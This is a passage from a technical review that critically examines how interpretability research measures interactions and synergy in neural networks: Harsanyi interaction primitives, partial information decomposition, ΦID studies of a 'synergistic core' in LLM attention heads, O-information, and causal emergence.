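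The empirical claim is that most of the 2ⁿ interactions are close to zero, which is false for the random table. This sparsity does not by itself imply that inputs interact. A purely additive function of ten words is very sparse because it has at most ten nonzero interactions, each for a single word.

### Adding OR interactions

Harsanyi interactions describe AND relationships, in which an effect appears only when all the inputs in a set are present, but they describe OR relationships badly. If a network outputs 1 whenever at least one of ten blue patches is visible and 0 otherwise, the Harsanyi formula gives 1,023 interactions, each +1 or −1.

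The group's later papers therefore split the output v into two parts, v/2 + γ for AND interactions and v/2 − γ for OR interactions. An OR interaction contributes its effect when at least one of its inputs is present. Allowing both types gives about twice as many unknowns as outputs, so many different sets of interactions match the network exactly. A fitting procedure finds a sparse set by adjusting γ separately for each masked input to minimise the total absolute size of all interactions.

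Some of the reported sparsity therefore comes from the method. Chen, Lou and colleagues found in *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) that their fitted interactions were sparser than the original Harsanyi interactions of the same networks. But fitting cannot make every function sparse, because no short list of interactions can reproduce 1,024 unrelated numbers.

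### The sparsity proof

At the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, gave conditions under which a network has few large interactions, whatever its architecture:

1. Bounded order. The network's output has no nonzero derivatives above some order M, which implies that no more than M inputs interact at once. Networks built from neurons that set negative values to zero have no high-order derivatives in the strict sense. For them, it is enough to assume directly that interactions above order M are zero.
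2. Monotonicity. The average output over all ways of leaving m inputs unmasked does not fall as m rises. An extra word may lower the score in a particular sentence fragment, but not on average.
3. No sharp degradation. Let ū(m) be that average minus the output for the fully masked input. Then for some constant p and every m′ ≤ m, ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p ū(m). With p = 1.18, masking half of the words must leave on average at least 44% of the rise that the full sentence produces.

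They checked these conditions on three language models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, using ten words from each of 1,000 sentences. Monotonicity held for 85–90% of sentences, and p averaged between 1.11 and 1.18. This was a weak test of the bounded-order condition because, with M set to 9, the condition excluded only the interaction among all ten words.

On average, 29 to 51 of the 1,024 possible interactions were large, meaning at least 5% of the size of the largest. The proof's upper bound averaged 184 to 293, so it was correct but loose. Sentences that violated monotonicity, which the proof does not cover, also had fairly few large interactions, 43 to 80 on average. In an earlier version, *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) called monotonicity "a relatively ideal case" because background patches or articles such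 as "the" can break it. They suggested restricting the analysis to inputs related to the task.

The proof also depends on how far positive and negative interactions cancel. Monotonicity and the limit on degradation constrain only averages, and the averages determine only the sum of all interactions of each order. Suppose we take a function of ten inputs, add 1 to the interactions of twenty pairs, and subtract 1 from those of twenty other pairs. All the averages stay the same, so the function meets the three conditions as well as before, but up to forty more interactions are now large. Ren and colleagues therefore divide their bound by the fraction of the interactions' total absolute size that remains after cancellation. When that fraction is tiny, the bound can be too high to be useful.

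Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) restated the group's theory in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, reducing its conditions to two, monotonicity and smoothness. Smoothness means that the average gain from unmasking one more input changes only gradually. The new bound also requires dividing by the uncancelled fraction, which they measured rather than derived. The fraction averaged 0.376 in language models and 0.247 in image networks. These values are reassuring, but researchers can obtain them only by first computing the interactions whose number the theory is supposed to bound.

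Some functions have no sparse description of this kind. For example, if the output is +1 for an odd number of unmasked inputs and −1 for an even number, every interaction of order k has size 2^k. Random noise has a similar effect. An interaction of order k is computed by adding and subtracting 2^k outputs, so independent errors in those outputs give it 2^k times the variance of a single error. The standard deviation of the noise in a sixth-order interaction is thus eight times that in one output. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning language models, describes the group's remedy, which is to estimate a small noise term and remove it before computing the interactions.

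### Tests of sparsity, transfer and discriminative power

In 2023, Li and Zhang reasoned that if interactions were only a mathematical transformation, they would probably not recur across inputs or networks. They tested this on small networks trained on tables, images and 3D point clouds. For each input, about 20 to 80 interactions were more than 5% as large as the largest one. Within one category, such as motorbikes, a list of 30 to 100 interactions usually contained more than 60–80% of the large interactions in an individual example.

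Between 50% and 95% of one network's large interactions were also large in another network trained separately for the same task, with the highest overlap for the strongest interactions. Random sets of interactions overlapped by less than 5%, but this is a weak comparison because they were drawn from all possible subsets of the inputs. Ten inputs have only 55 subsets of one or two members. If two networks each had 40 large interactions among those 55, we would expect 73% of them to match by chance. A better control would draw random sets with the same distribution of orders as the networks' large interactions.

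Li and Zhang measured an interaction's discriminative power by how consistently it pushed examples of one category in the same direction. The average score was usually above 0.8, where 1 means that the effect always had the same sign and 0.5 means an even split. In small samples, even random signs would average more than 0.5. For example, an interaction that is large in only three examples would average 0.75 if its signs were random. Li and Zhang partly corrected for this by giving frequent interactions more weight.

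They also created conditions in which interactions should stop recurring, by giving more training examples random labels or adding noise to the inputs. Transfer and discriminative power both fell. These drops are better evidence than the match between outputs and interactions, which stays perfect even in a badly trained network. When colour alone was enough to separate birds from backgrounds, interactions among several patches became weak, as expected if the network had learned a simple shortcut.

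In 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported results for larger models, namely image networks, a point-cloud network and language models with up to 14 billion parameters. The average number of large interactions per input ranged from 10 to 79, out of about 2,000 interactions for images and text. The 100 largest interactions, plus a constant, reproduced the outputs on all masked versions of the inputs with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit. For text, about 100 numbers therefore closely approximated 1,024 outputs. The number of large interactions did not depend much on model size.

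*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of language models on the same prompts. It counted an interaction as shared if both models had it with the same sign. The models shared only 2 to 22 interactions per prediction and had 58 to 78 unshared ones, but the shared interactions were stronger and usually involved fewer words. Among the more advanced models, shared interactions accounted for 61–77% of the prediction score. Older models such as BERT and Falcon-7B had less in common with the rest.

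That percentage compares net contributions. If a model's shared interactions add up to 1 and its other interactions are +5 and −4.8, the shared ones account for 1/1.2, or 83%, of the score, even though the others total 9.8 when their signs are ignored. Lou and colleagues regard such cancelling interactions as similar to noise. On masked inputs, however, one of the two may be active without the other, and the model's output then depends heavily on it. The researchers also made agreement more likely by choosing, for each prompt, the next word that the two models jointly ranked highest.

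### How interactions change during training

The group has also tracked interactions through training. According to *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024), a network with random weights mainly has interactions of medium order. Chance alone would produce a similar pattern, since ten inputs have 252 subsets of five but only ten of one. Training first weakens the medium- and high-order interactions, then adds interactions of gradually rising order. The second phase coincides with a growing gap between the network's error on training data and on new data, the usual sign of overfitting. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) offers a mathematical proof of the two phases.

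Zhang and colleagues tested the link to overfitting by training two copies of an image network on separate halves of a dataset. They called an interaction generalisable if it was large and had the same sign in both copies. Generalisable interactions accounted for more than 70% of the total effect at first order, compared with about 33% at sixth order. High-order interactions may reflect peculiarities of the training data, but they also amplify noise more, so we would expect them to replicate less often even without overfitting.

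Individual interactions follow more varied paths. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Primitive Interactions During the Training of DNNs*, took the 100 interactions per input that were strongest at any point in training and sorted them by how they developed. The table gives the average number of each type in three image networks:

| Type | Course during training | ResNet-20, MNIST | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet |
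|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | grows steadily | 49.6 | 33.4 | 4.0 |
| Withdrawn | grows, then shrinks | 18.2 | 26.2 | 39.0 |
| Forgotten | is present at the start and fades | 18.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 |
| Betraying | changes sign | 12.6 | 17.8 | 20.4 |
| Fluctuating | swings around zero | 1.6 | 6.0 | 16.2 |

MNIST consists of handwritten digits, and the other two datasets contain more varied images. On Tiny ImageNet, only 4 of the 100 interactions grew steadily. The selection favours short-lived interactions, because an interaction that was strong for a few rounds of training qualifies even if the finished network has lost it. Even so, we can learn little about how a network developed its interactions from a list of those it has after training.

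### From large interactions to concepts inside the network

Zhang is an author of all the experiments described so far, apart from the work on noise, whose authorship is less clear. Even if other groups replicate them, finding that few interactions are large would not by itself show that the network contains these concepts.

The size and sign of an interaction depend on the masking value. Let v = x₁x₂, with both inputs equal to 1. If masking sets each input to 0, the interaction of the pair is 1. If masking sets each input to 0.5, the four outputs are 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so the interaction is 0.25. If masking sets one input to 2 and the other to 0, the interaction is −1. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) states that every explanation method based on removing features is sensitive to this choice. Zhang's group has used average values, zeros, the centre of a point cloud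 and special embeddings for words as masking values. It has also used sparsity as a criterion for choosing the masking value, which makes sparsity measured with that value weaker evidence about the network.

Masked inputs may also be unlike anything in the training data. If eight of a sentence's ten words are replaced with the same artificial vector, the network's response may not reflect how it handles ordinary text. Ren and colleagues reply that partly hidden objects are common in practice and that a well-trained network should classify them sensibly. This argument is more convincing for images than for text. Ren, Zheng and colleagues argue that masking with average values reduces the problem, though an average of many images need not look like any real one.

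Computing the interactions among n inputs exactly requires 2ⁿ model outputs, which is 1,024 for ten inputs, about a million for twenty and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred. Experiments therefore usually cover about ten words or patches and leave the rest of the input unchanged. In some of the 2026 experiments, researchers chose the phrases by hand, and in others they drew ten meaningful words at random from each prompt. The resulting interactions describe how those ten inputs combine in that context, and a different choice could give different interactions. Lou and colleagues acknowledge how much computation this takes and note that they tested neither the largest models nor the generation of longer texts. Other researchers' methods, such as SPEX and ProxySPEX, aim to find interactions with less computation by relying on sparsity.

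Harsanyi interactions also do not show where in a network a computation happens, because any two networks with the same outputs on all masked inputs have the same interactions. For example, when a and b are each 0 or 1, the toy neuron max(0, a + b − 1.5) gives the same outputs as a network that computes (a + b − |a − b|)/4. Their interactions are therefore identical, although their intermediate steps differ.

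Zhang and colleagues accept that the interactions belong to the whole network and not to specific neurons. They regard this as an advantage, because interactions recur across networks while individual neurons do not, and they suggest that interactions may be the more fundamental description. But networks trained well for the same task should give similar outputs, and their interactions may agree for that reason alone. Zhang and colleagues also concede in the same paper that AND and OR interactions are not the only possible representation of what a network does and are "not fully equivalent to the true function".

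In their 2025 study of training, Ren, Zheng and colleagues moved part of the analysis inside the network. Instead of masking words or patches, they masked the ten directions along which an intermediate layer's activation for a given input varied most during training, and measured how the later layers responded. This requires only about 2¹⁰ outputs, however large the input, and the ten directions preserved most of the networks' accuracy (for example, 0.90 compared with 0.95 in one case and 0.97 compared with 0.98 in another). The interactions are now between directions inside the network, but a direction that varies a lot during training need not correspond to any one property of the input. Ren, Zheng and colleagues write that their interactions mix several meanings and are not equivalent to semantic concepts.

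## Information that only several parts together carry

Several parts of a network carry information synergistically when together they provide information about a target that none of them provides alone. The target can be anything that varies, such as the next word or the parts' own later activity. A researcher records the parts' activity while the network processes many inputs, then estimates the mutual information between each part and the target, and between all the parts together and the target. Unlike computing Harsanyi interactions, this does not require masking inputs.

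### Partial information decomposition with two sources

Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced partial information decomposition (PID) in 2010. For two sources X₁ and X₂ and a target Y, PID divides the information into a redundant part R, which either source provides, unique parts U₁ and U₂, which only one source provides, and a synergistic part S, which only the two together provide:

- I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁
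- I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂
- I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

Researchers can estimate the left-hand sides from data, but that gives three equations for four unknowns. Adding the same amount to both R and S and subtracting it from both U₁ and U₂ gives another solution. The data therefore determine only the difference between S and R, which is S − R = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y).

If no term may be negative, the equations have only one solution in some cases, such as exclusive-or. Here X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits, and Y is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Whatever the value of X₁, Y is 1 half the time, so X₁ alone carries 0 bits about Y. The same is true of X₂. Together they determine Y, so they jointly carry 1 bit about it. Since no term is negative, the first two equations imply that R, U₁ and U₂ are all zero, and the third then gives S = 1.

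In the copied-bit case, X₁, X₂ and Y are always the same fair bit, so all three left-hand sides equal 1. Subtracting the first equation from the third gives U₂ + S = 0, so both are zero. The second equation then gives R = 1, and the first gives U₁ = 0, so all the information is redundant.

The equations have no single solution for the toy neuron that fires only when two heads both write 1. Each head carries 0.31 bits about whether the neuron fires, and together they carry 0.81 bits, so the synergy S exceeds the redundancy R by 0.19. Any R between 0 and 0.31 satisfies the equations, so S can be anywhere between 0.19 and 0.50. A researcher has to define one of the four terms independently to get a single answer.

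### Choosing a redundancy function

Many researchers use the minimum-mutual-information (MMI) choice, which sets the redundancy to the smaller of the two single-source values, R = min{I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y)}. This is the largest redundancy that the equations allow, so it gives the largest synergy, 0.50 bits for the toy neuron. Riedl and Rosas describe MMI as the standard choice for Gaussian variables but warn that it may not suit other kinds.

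Williams and Beer's original function, I_min, compares the sources separately for each value y of the target:

I_min = Σ p(y) min{I(Y=y;X₁), I(Y=y;X₂)}.

Here I(Y=y;X₁) is the information that X₁ provides about the particular value y. I_min takes the smaller of the two sources' amounts for each value of Y and then averages the results, whereas MMI averages each source's amounts first and then takes the smaller average.

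In 2014, Nils Bertschinger and colleagues proposed a definition that starts from unique information. It considers every joint distribution Q that preserves how each source, X₁ and X₂, relates to Y but lets the relation between the sources change. The unique information of X₁ is the smallest value, across these distributions, of I_Q(Y;X₁|X₂), the information about Y that X₁ adds once X₂ is known. Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, apply this definition to the written steps of a model's reasoning. They treat a step as repetitive if it has high redundancy with earlier steps.

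The three definitions can disagree completely about synergy. Suppose that the target is one of three equally likely words, that one neuron is active only on the first word and that another is active only on the second. Each neuron carries 0.92 bits about the word, and together they identify it, which is 1.58 bits. The definitions divide this total as follows:

| Definition | Redundant | Unique to each neuron | Synergistic |
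|---|---|---|---|
| MMI | 0.92 | 0 | 0.67 |
| I_min | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Bertschinger and colleagues | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0 |

One can defend either a positive value or zero for the information that only the two neurons together carry. The value seems positive because identifying the third word requires knowing that both neurons are inactive, but it could also be zero because each neuron only indicates whether its own word is present.

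No definition satisfies every reasonable requirement. One natural requirement is that two independent sources share no redundancy about a target that consists of just those two sources. MMI violates it. For two independent bits and such a target, MMI gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, though it would be more natural to count each bit as unique information.

With three sources, this requirement forces some terms to be negative. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, X₃ their exclusive-or, and the target all three, which contains 2 bits. Any two of the bits determine the third, so the target is equivalent to any pair, and under the requirement no two single bits are redundant. But 1 bit is available either from X₁ or from X₂ and X₃ together, and the same holds for X₂ and for X₃. These three terms add up to 3 bits, 1 more than the target contains, so another term must be −1 or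 lower. Riedl and Rosas conclude that no definition is best for every purpose. They advise researchers to state which one they used and to check the result with at least one other.

### Synergy in a plain sum

Two sources can have synergy about a target without interacting to produce it. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, and let Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise, where the noise also has variance 1. Y has a variance of 3. Knowing either source reduces it to 2, so each carries ½ log₂(3/2) = 0.29 bits. Knowing both reduces it to 1, so together they carry ½ log₂ 3 = 0.79 bits. Synergy therefore exceeds redundancy by 0.21 bits, so every definition without negative terms gives at least 0.21 bits of synergy, and MMI gives 0.50. Yet raising X₁ by one unit raises Y by one unit whatever the value of X₂, so the interaction contrast is zero.

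The synergy arises because, for someone who knows only one source, the other acts as noise. Halder and colleagues illustrate synergy with a sum in which one step computes 3x, another computes 2y, and the answer is 3x + 2y. Riedl and Rosas warn against inferring a mechanism from PID terms. To show that a mechanism is non-additive, they recommend removing parts, or fitting models of increasing interaction order and comparing the fits.

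The amount of synergy also depends on what one counts as a part. In the exclusive-or case, we can replace X₂ with a variable P that is 1 when X₁ and X₂ differ and 0 otherwise. X₁ and P together contain the same information as X₁ and X₂, and they are also independent fair bits. But Y equals P, so all the information about Y is unique to P and the synergy is zero. Information that is synergistic between two neurons may therefore be unique to a single SAE latent, if that latent corresponds to the right combination of the neurons.

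### More than two sources

With three sources, PID has 18 terms, because it needs separate terms for cases such as information available either from X₁ alone or from X₂ and X₃ together. Four sources give 166 terms, five give 7,579 and six give about 7.8 million. Riedl and Rosas consider the full decomposition intractable for six or more sources, and a language model has hundreds or thousands of heads. Researchers therefore decompose small groups, such as all pairs, and average the results, or they calculate a summary.

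The most common summary is the O-information, Ω. For n variables, with X₋ⱼ standing for all of them except the jth,

Ω = (n − 2) H(X₁,…,Xₙ) + Σⱼ [H(Xⱼ) − H(X₋ⱼ)].

The measure Ω treats all variables alike, with none designated as the target. It is negative when synergy dominates and positive when redundancy does. For three variables, Ω equals R − S, whichever variable is taken as the target. The three exclusive-or bits have a joint entropy of 2, and so does any pair of them, so Ω = 2 + 3(1 − 2) = −1. For three copies of one bit, Ω = 1 + 3(1 − 1) = +1.

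A system made of an exclusive-or triple and a separate copied triple has an O-information (Ω) of 0, the same as six unrelated bits. Riedl and Rosas therefore recommend reporting O-information together with a measure of how strongly the variables depend on one another overall.

### The synergistic core

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious use of these ideas on language models so far. Its method comes from a 2022 study by Andrea Luppi and colleagues, who found that synergy in the human brain is concentrated in regions associated with complex cognition, and redundancy in sensory and motor regions.

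They gave models prompts from six categories, ranging from grammar correction to writing a dialogue in which one character comforts another. Each model generated 100 tokens per prompt. At every token, they recorded the length (L2 norm) of each attention head's output vector, which gave a series of 100 numbers per head for each prompt. They did this for models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, they recorded experts instead of heads. Experts are alternative MLPs within a layer, and only a few of them process any given token.

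For every pair of heads, they then measured how much information the two norms at one token carry about the two norms at the next. Integrated information decomposition (ΦID), an extension of PID, divides this information by how the pair carries it now and how it carries it one step later. The pair can carry information in four ways at each step, so ΦID has 4 × 4 = 16 terms. They used two of these terms, the information that is synergistic at both steps and the information that is redundant at both steps.

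For an example of the first, imagine drawing two bits at random at every step, with the rule that they must match if the previous two matched and differ if the previous two differed. If the first two bits are equally likely to match or differ, neither bit alone reveals anything about the next step, but the two together reveal 1 bit of information, which is whether the next two will match.

Finally, they averaged each head's synergy and redundancy over all its pairs, ranked the heads on both measures and subtracted one rank from the other. Averaged by layer, this score formed an inverted U in all the models, with relatively synergistic heads in the middle layers and relatively redundant ones in the early and late layers. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle region a synergistic core. Its network of pairwise synergies had short paths between heads, while the network of redundancies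 split into clusters, as Luppi and colleagues had found in the brain.

They also applied the method to saved checkpoints of Pythia-1B. The scores looked random at the earliest steps of training, and the inverted U appeared gradually as training continued. The architecture alone therefore does not produce the pattern, at least in this model.

To test whether the core matters for behaviour, the researchers removed heads one after another, starting with the most synergistic. They ran the intact and damaged models on text the intact model had written and compared their next-token probabilities. They also removed heads in random order five times, which changed the predictions less. In another test, they added noise to the weights of the 25% most synergistic heads, the 25% most redundant heads or a random set of the same size. Accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition maths problems, fell most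 when the noise was in the synergistic heads and least when it was in the redundant ones.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B further while updating only the more synergistic half of its heads, the more redundant half or a random half. With reinforcement learning on MATH problems, training the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy. Its advantage, measured as Hedges' g with five runs each, was about 1.4 over the random half and 5.0 over the redundant half. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of runs within a group, with a correction for small samples. With supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, the three choices did not differ significantly. They attribute this to supervised fine-tuning tending to produce memorisation rather than generalisation.

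### What the scores of the heads measure

The norm of a head's output measures how strongly the head writes to the residual stream, but not what it writes. If a head writes one vector after a negation and the opposite vector otherwise, the norm stays the same, so the analysis treats the head as carrying no information. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the norm is a simplification and that they left out MLP layers, which contain a large share of a transformer's weights.

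The target of the measurement is also narrow: the same two norms one token later, not the meaning of the text, the model's next word or the correctness of an answer. Because the analysis covers only pairs, it misses information that only three or more heads together carry. For example, any two of three independent fair bits give no information about the parity of all three.

It is also unclear which redundancy function the study used. Its methods section gives the formula for I_min, but Riedl and Rosas write that it used MMI, and Rosas is an author of both papers. MMI seems more likely, because the formula for I_min sums over discrete values, while norms are continuous and the study doesn't mention sorting them into bins. The choice could affect the result, since MMI gives twice as much synergy as I_min in the three-word example.

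If the study did use MMI, its synergy score can be high for heads that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose that each of two heads' norms carries i bits about its own next value and none about the other's. For each way of reading the pair now and at the next step, the MMI version of ΦID takes the smallest mutual information between the parts concerned:

| Now \ next step | Either head | Head 1 | Head 2 | Both together |
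|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head | 0 | 0 | 0 | i |
| Head 1 | 0 | i | 0 | i |
| Head 2 | 0 | 0 | i | i |
| Both together | i | i | i | 2i |

The term for information that is synergistic at both steps is the sum of the table's entries, with a minus sign for each row and each column that belongs to a single head. The rows contribute i, 0, 0 and i, so the synergy is 2i. This equals all the information the pair carries about its future, and negative terms elsewhere in the decomposition balance it. The term for information that is redundant at both steps, in the top left corner, is zero. If the two heads instead have identical norms, every entry is i, so the synergy is zero and the redundancy is i.

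A high rank may therefore mean that a head's norm is predictable from its own past and unrelated to the norms of other heads. If so, the inverted U would show that heads vary more independently in the middle layers than in the outer layers, where their norms rise and fall together. That would tell us something about how the model is organised, but not that the middle layers integrate information. One could test this by pairing one head's series with another head's series from a different prompt, which preserves each head's own dynamics but removes any relation between them. If synergy stays as high, the relation between the heads did not produce it.

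Another difficulty is that some heads always rank highest, even if all the differences are tiny. To compare models, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. The curves therefore show where synergy is relatively high, but not how much of it there is.

### What the interventions on heads show

The ablation and noise experiments show that the ranking picks out heads that matter, but not that these heads matter because of their synergy. Removing a head also removes its unique and redundant information. If a head is the only one that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing it will do damage whether or not its norm has any synergy with other norms.

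Depth could also explain the results. The synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers and the redundant ones in the outer layers, while the random sets are spread over the whole model. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues matched the random sets by size but don't report matching them by layer. If heads in the middle layers matter more on average, removing synergistic heads would do the most damage, removing random heads less, and removing redundant heads the least, which is what they observed. A better control would draw random heads from the same layers in the same numbers, preferably with similar norms, since removing a larger vector usually has a larger effect.

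Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues expected damage to redundant heads to have little effect, because redundancy makes a system robust. This holds when a copy of the information survives, but if two heads carry the same information and noise disrupts both, the copy is lost too. The quarter of heads with the most redundancy may well include many such pairs. The small effect of disrupting them could therefore also mean that their information was unimportant for solving math problems.

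Other groups have found that removing middle layers often does little harm, which seems to conflict with the idea of a core that the model depends on. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the earlier benchmarks did not require models to integrate information. To test this, one could damage the same heads and compare tasks that need integration with equally difficult tasks that do not. Their noise experiment used only the MATH benchmark.

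The reinforcement-learning results are harder to explain by damage, but they have the same problem with depth, because the synergistic half contains more heads from the middle layers. The estimates are also imprecise. With five runs per group, the approximate 95% interval for the g of 1.4 is 0 to 2.8. The much larger g against the redundant half suggests both that training the core works well and that training mostly outer layers works badly. Each result is also the best of six checkpoints between steps 2,500 and 5,000, chosen on the same benchmark that the study reports. This raises the scores of all three groups, especially where accuracy fluctuates most.

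### A second group's measurements

In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Shen and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences (a different team from Quanshi Zhang's) applied ΦID to the heads and layers of other models. They mainly studied Qwen3-8B-Base, recording it while it answered ten questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. They also found the most synergistic heads in the middle layers and the most redundant ones in the outer layers.

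The location of the synergistic region varied more in their results than "middle layers" implies. In Qwen3-4B, the region lay in the early-to-middle layers, and in Qwen3-14B it was broader. The result also depended on the choice of parts. When they treated whole layers as the parts and recorded only the MLP output, synergy increased gradually toward the later intermediate layers. Adding the output of the attention heads produced a more distinct peak.

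Zhang and colleagues also removed heads from Gemma3-12B-IT in three orders. Accuracy on GSM8K fell fastest when they removed the most synergistic heads first, more slowly in random order, and slowest when they removed the most redundant heads first. They left out the first and last layers, which reduces the problem of depth, but they drew the random order from all the remaining layers together.

Zhang and colleagues' results agree with those of Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, so the pattern is less likely to depend on one team's choice of prompts or models. The agreement doesn't rule out a problem with the method, because both teams measured heads by their norms, analyzed them in pairs and used the same two terms of ΦID. Zhang and colleagues state that they used MMI, so the calculation for unrelated heads applies directly to their scores.

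They also used a Gaussian estimator, which calculates information from variances and correlations alone. It cannot detect exclusive-or synergy. No two of the three variables are correlated in that case, so its estimate of the information the sources carry about the target, even together, would be zero. The scores therefore reflect how norms correlate over time. Because the estimator can detect the synergy in a plain sum, a high score is not evidence for a non-additive computation.

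Some of their other experiments don't depend on ΦID. Skipping a middle layer of the model changed later layers more than skipping an outer layer did. They also trained probes to recognise abstract patterns such as ABBA in sequences of words, and the probes trained on middle layers transferred best to a new vocabulary. Both results suggest that the middle layers do something distinctive, but neither experiment measures synergy.

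### The case for basing claims of emergence on synergy

Riedl and Rosas call a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task. They apply this criterion to heads, groups of AI agents, and teams of people and AI. They argue that the criterion is falsifiable and that, unlike Wei and colleagues' definition of emergent abilities, it does not depend on a benchmark's scoring method.

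They recommend one test for synergy between pairs of parts about their joint future, to find out whether a system could support any emergent variable, and another for checking whether a particular large-scale variable has information about the future that the parts do not have. A simpler score, Ψ, compares how well such a variable predicts its own future with how well the parts predict it. They also distinguish levels of evidence: detecting synergy, locating it, identifying its causal role, controlling it and predicting new cases.

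Riedl and Rosas draw testable predictions from their proposal. One concerns grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later abruptly begins to generalise. They expect the network's internal representation to shift from redundancy to synergy when accuracy on new examples jumps. The O-information should then change from positive to negative, and a smooth drift that follows accuracy on the training data would count against their proposal. They also predict that models do worse on tasks whose answers depend on considering several facts jointly, even after controlling for how difficult people find the tasks. Their example is a question that models have answered wrongly: whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there to be washed.

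Riedl and Rosas answer the objection that PID is hard to compute and needs too much data by saying that researchers can keep simpler measures and use PID to interpret them. O-information is easier to calculate, but they think understanding its value requires the distinction between synergy and redundancy. Methods such as causal abstraction, which tests whether a high-level description matches a network's internal steps, can identify large-scale variables. In their view, though, these methods do not identify which type of information an interaction carries about a target. Another objection is that heads, groups of agents and human-AI teams work by very different mechanisms. Riedl and Rosas agree, and say that the success or failure of their predictions will show whether the common framework is more than an analogy.

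A more serious difficulty is whether synergy is only necessary for emergence or also sufficient. The phrase "only if" makes it necessary, so finding synergy would not be enough to establish emergence. But in their analysis of people working with AI, Riedl and Rosas treat any positive amount of synergy as enough to meet their criterion. Two independent signals that add up to a third would then count as an emergent system. Wimsatt's conditions would classify the sum as a mere aggregate, and few researchers would call it emergent. Riedl and Rosas evidently would, since they describe the mechanism behind the synergy in their own analysis as additive.

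They also concede that the theory does not specify which parts, target, timescale or redundancy function to use. Changing the parts can turn all the synergy in an exclusive-or into unique information, so two researchers studying the same network can reach opposite conclusions about emergence without either making a mistake. The criterion makes their disagreement explicit by requiring each to state these choices, but it does not settle who is right.

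Riedl and Rosas use the synergistic-core study as their example for language models, but it does not quite meet their standard because its target is the future norms of the heads rather than an outcome relevant to a task. They count its ablations as evidence of a causal role and its reinforcement learning as evidence of control. Both classifications seem premature without a comparison to random heads from the same layers.

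### How common synergy is

Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026) show in *Statistical Dark Matter* that synergy is common among mathematically possible systems, so evidence of it is less informative than it would be if synergy were rare. They drew probability distributions at random and calculated the O-information of each, which is negative when synergy dominates. For binary variables, with every distribution equally likely, their formula gives an average of about −1.6 bits for ten variables, and each additional variable lowers it by 0.28 bits. The average falls even faster for random Gaussian systems, and with eight variables they needed more than 1,000 draws to find one such system in which redundancy dominated.

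If each variable has at most one direct cause, as in a tree or a chain, Ω is never negative, so redundancy is at least as strong as synergy. But if several independent variables jointly determine another, Ω is zero or negative, whatever function combines them.

A neuron that takes input from many heads has several causes in this sense. If the heads vary independently, redundancy can never dominate among their outputs and the neuron's response. For the toy neuron and its two heads, Ω is −0.19. In real networks, the heads' outputs are correlated, so redundancy can dominate. But we should expect some synergy wherever a component combines several inputs, even in an untrained network.

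Liardi and colleagues caution that nobody knows whether large real systems are as synergistic as random ones. Evolution, for example, may favour redundancy because it protects against errors. Liardi and colleagues' results concern the balance between synergy and redundancy in a whole set of variables, so they do not predict how much synergy a single pair of heads should have. They do show that claiming a network contains synergy is a weak claim without a null model.

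Limited data also create apparent synergy. Suppose a researcher sorts two sources and a target, all unrelated, into four equally likely bins each and takes 100 samples. Chance alone makes each source seem to carry roughly 0.06 bits about the target, and both together roughly 0.32 bits, because there are more combinations for chance to fill unevenly. The MMI synergy is then about 0.26 bits, when the true value is zero. Successive tokens in a text are not independent samples, which makes the problem worse.

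For measurements over time, Riedl and Rosas recommend shuffling each series in blocks, which preserves its short-term behavior but breaks its alignment with the others. The earliest Pythia checkpoints in Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues' study serve as the untrained control. Running the trained model on shuffled text would show whether the pattern depends on what the text means.

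## Large-scale variables that predict better than their parts

Two theories go by the name "causal emergence", and they can lead to different conclusions about the same system. Both concern large-scale variables computed from the states of a system's parts, such as the average position of a flock of birds. Fernando Rosas, Pedro Mediano and colleagues call such a variable emergent if it predicts the system's future in a way that no part does alone. Erik Hoel and colleagues call a coarse description of a system emergent if interventions on it determine their effects more sharply than interventions on the detailed description do.

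### Prediction beyond any single part

In *Reconciling emergences*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) consider a system of n parts at a time t and at a later time t′. A variable V depends only on the parts' states at time t, so it can't predict the future better than the full state does, and no variable would count as emergent if it had to. They therefore call V causally emergent if it carries information about the future that is unique, in the sense of PID, relative to each single part. A stricter version compares V with every group of up to k parts.

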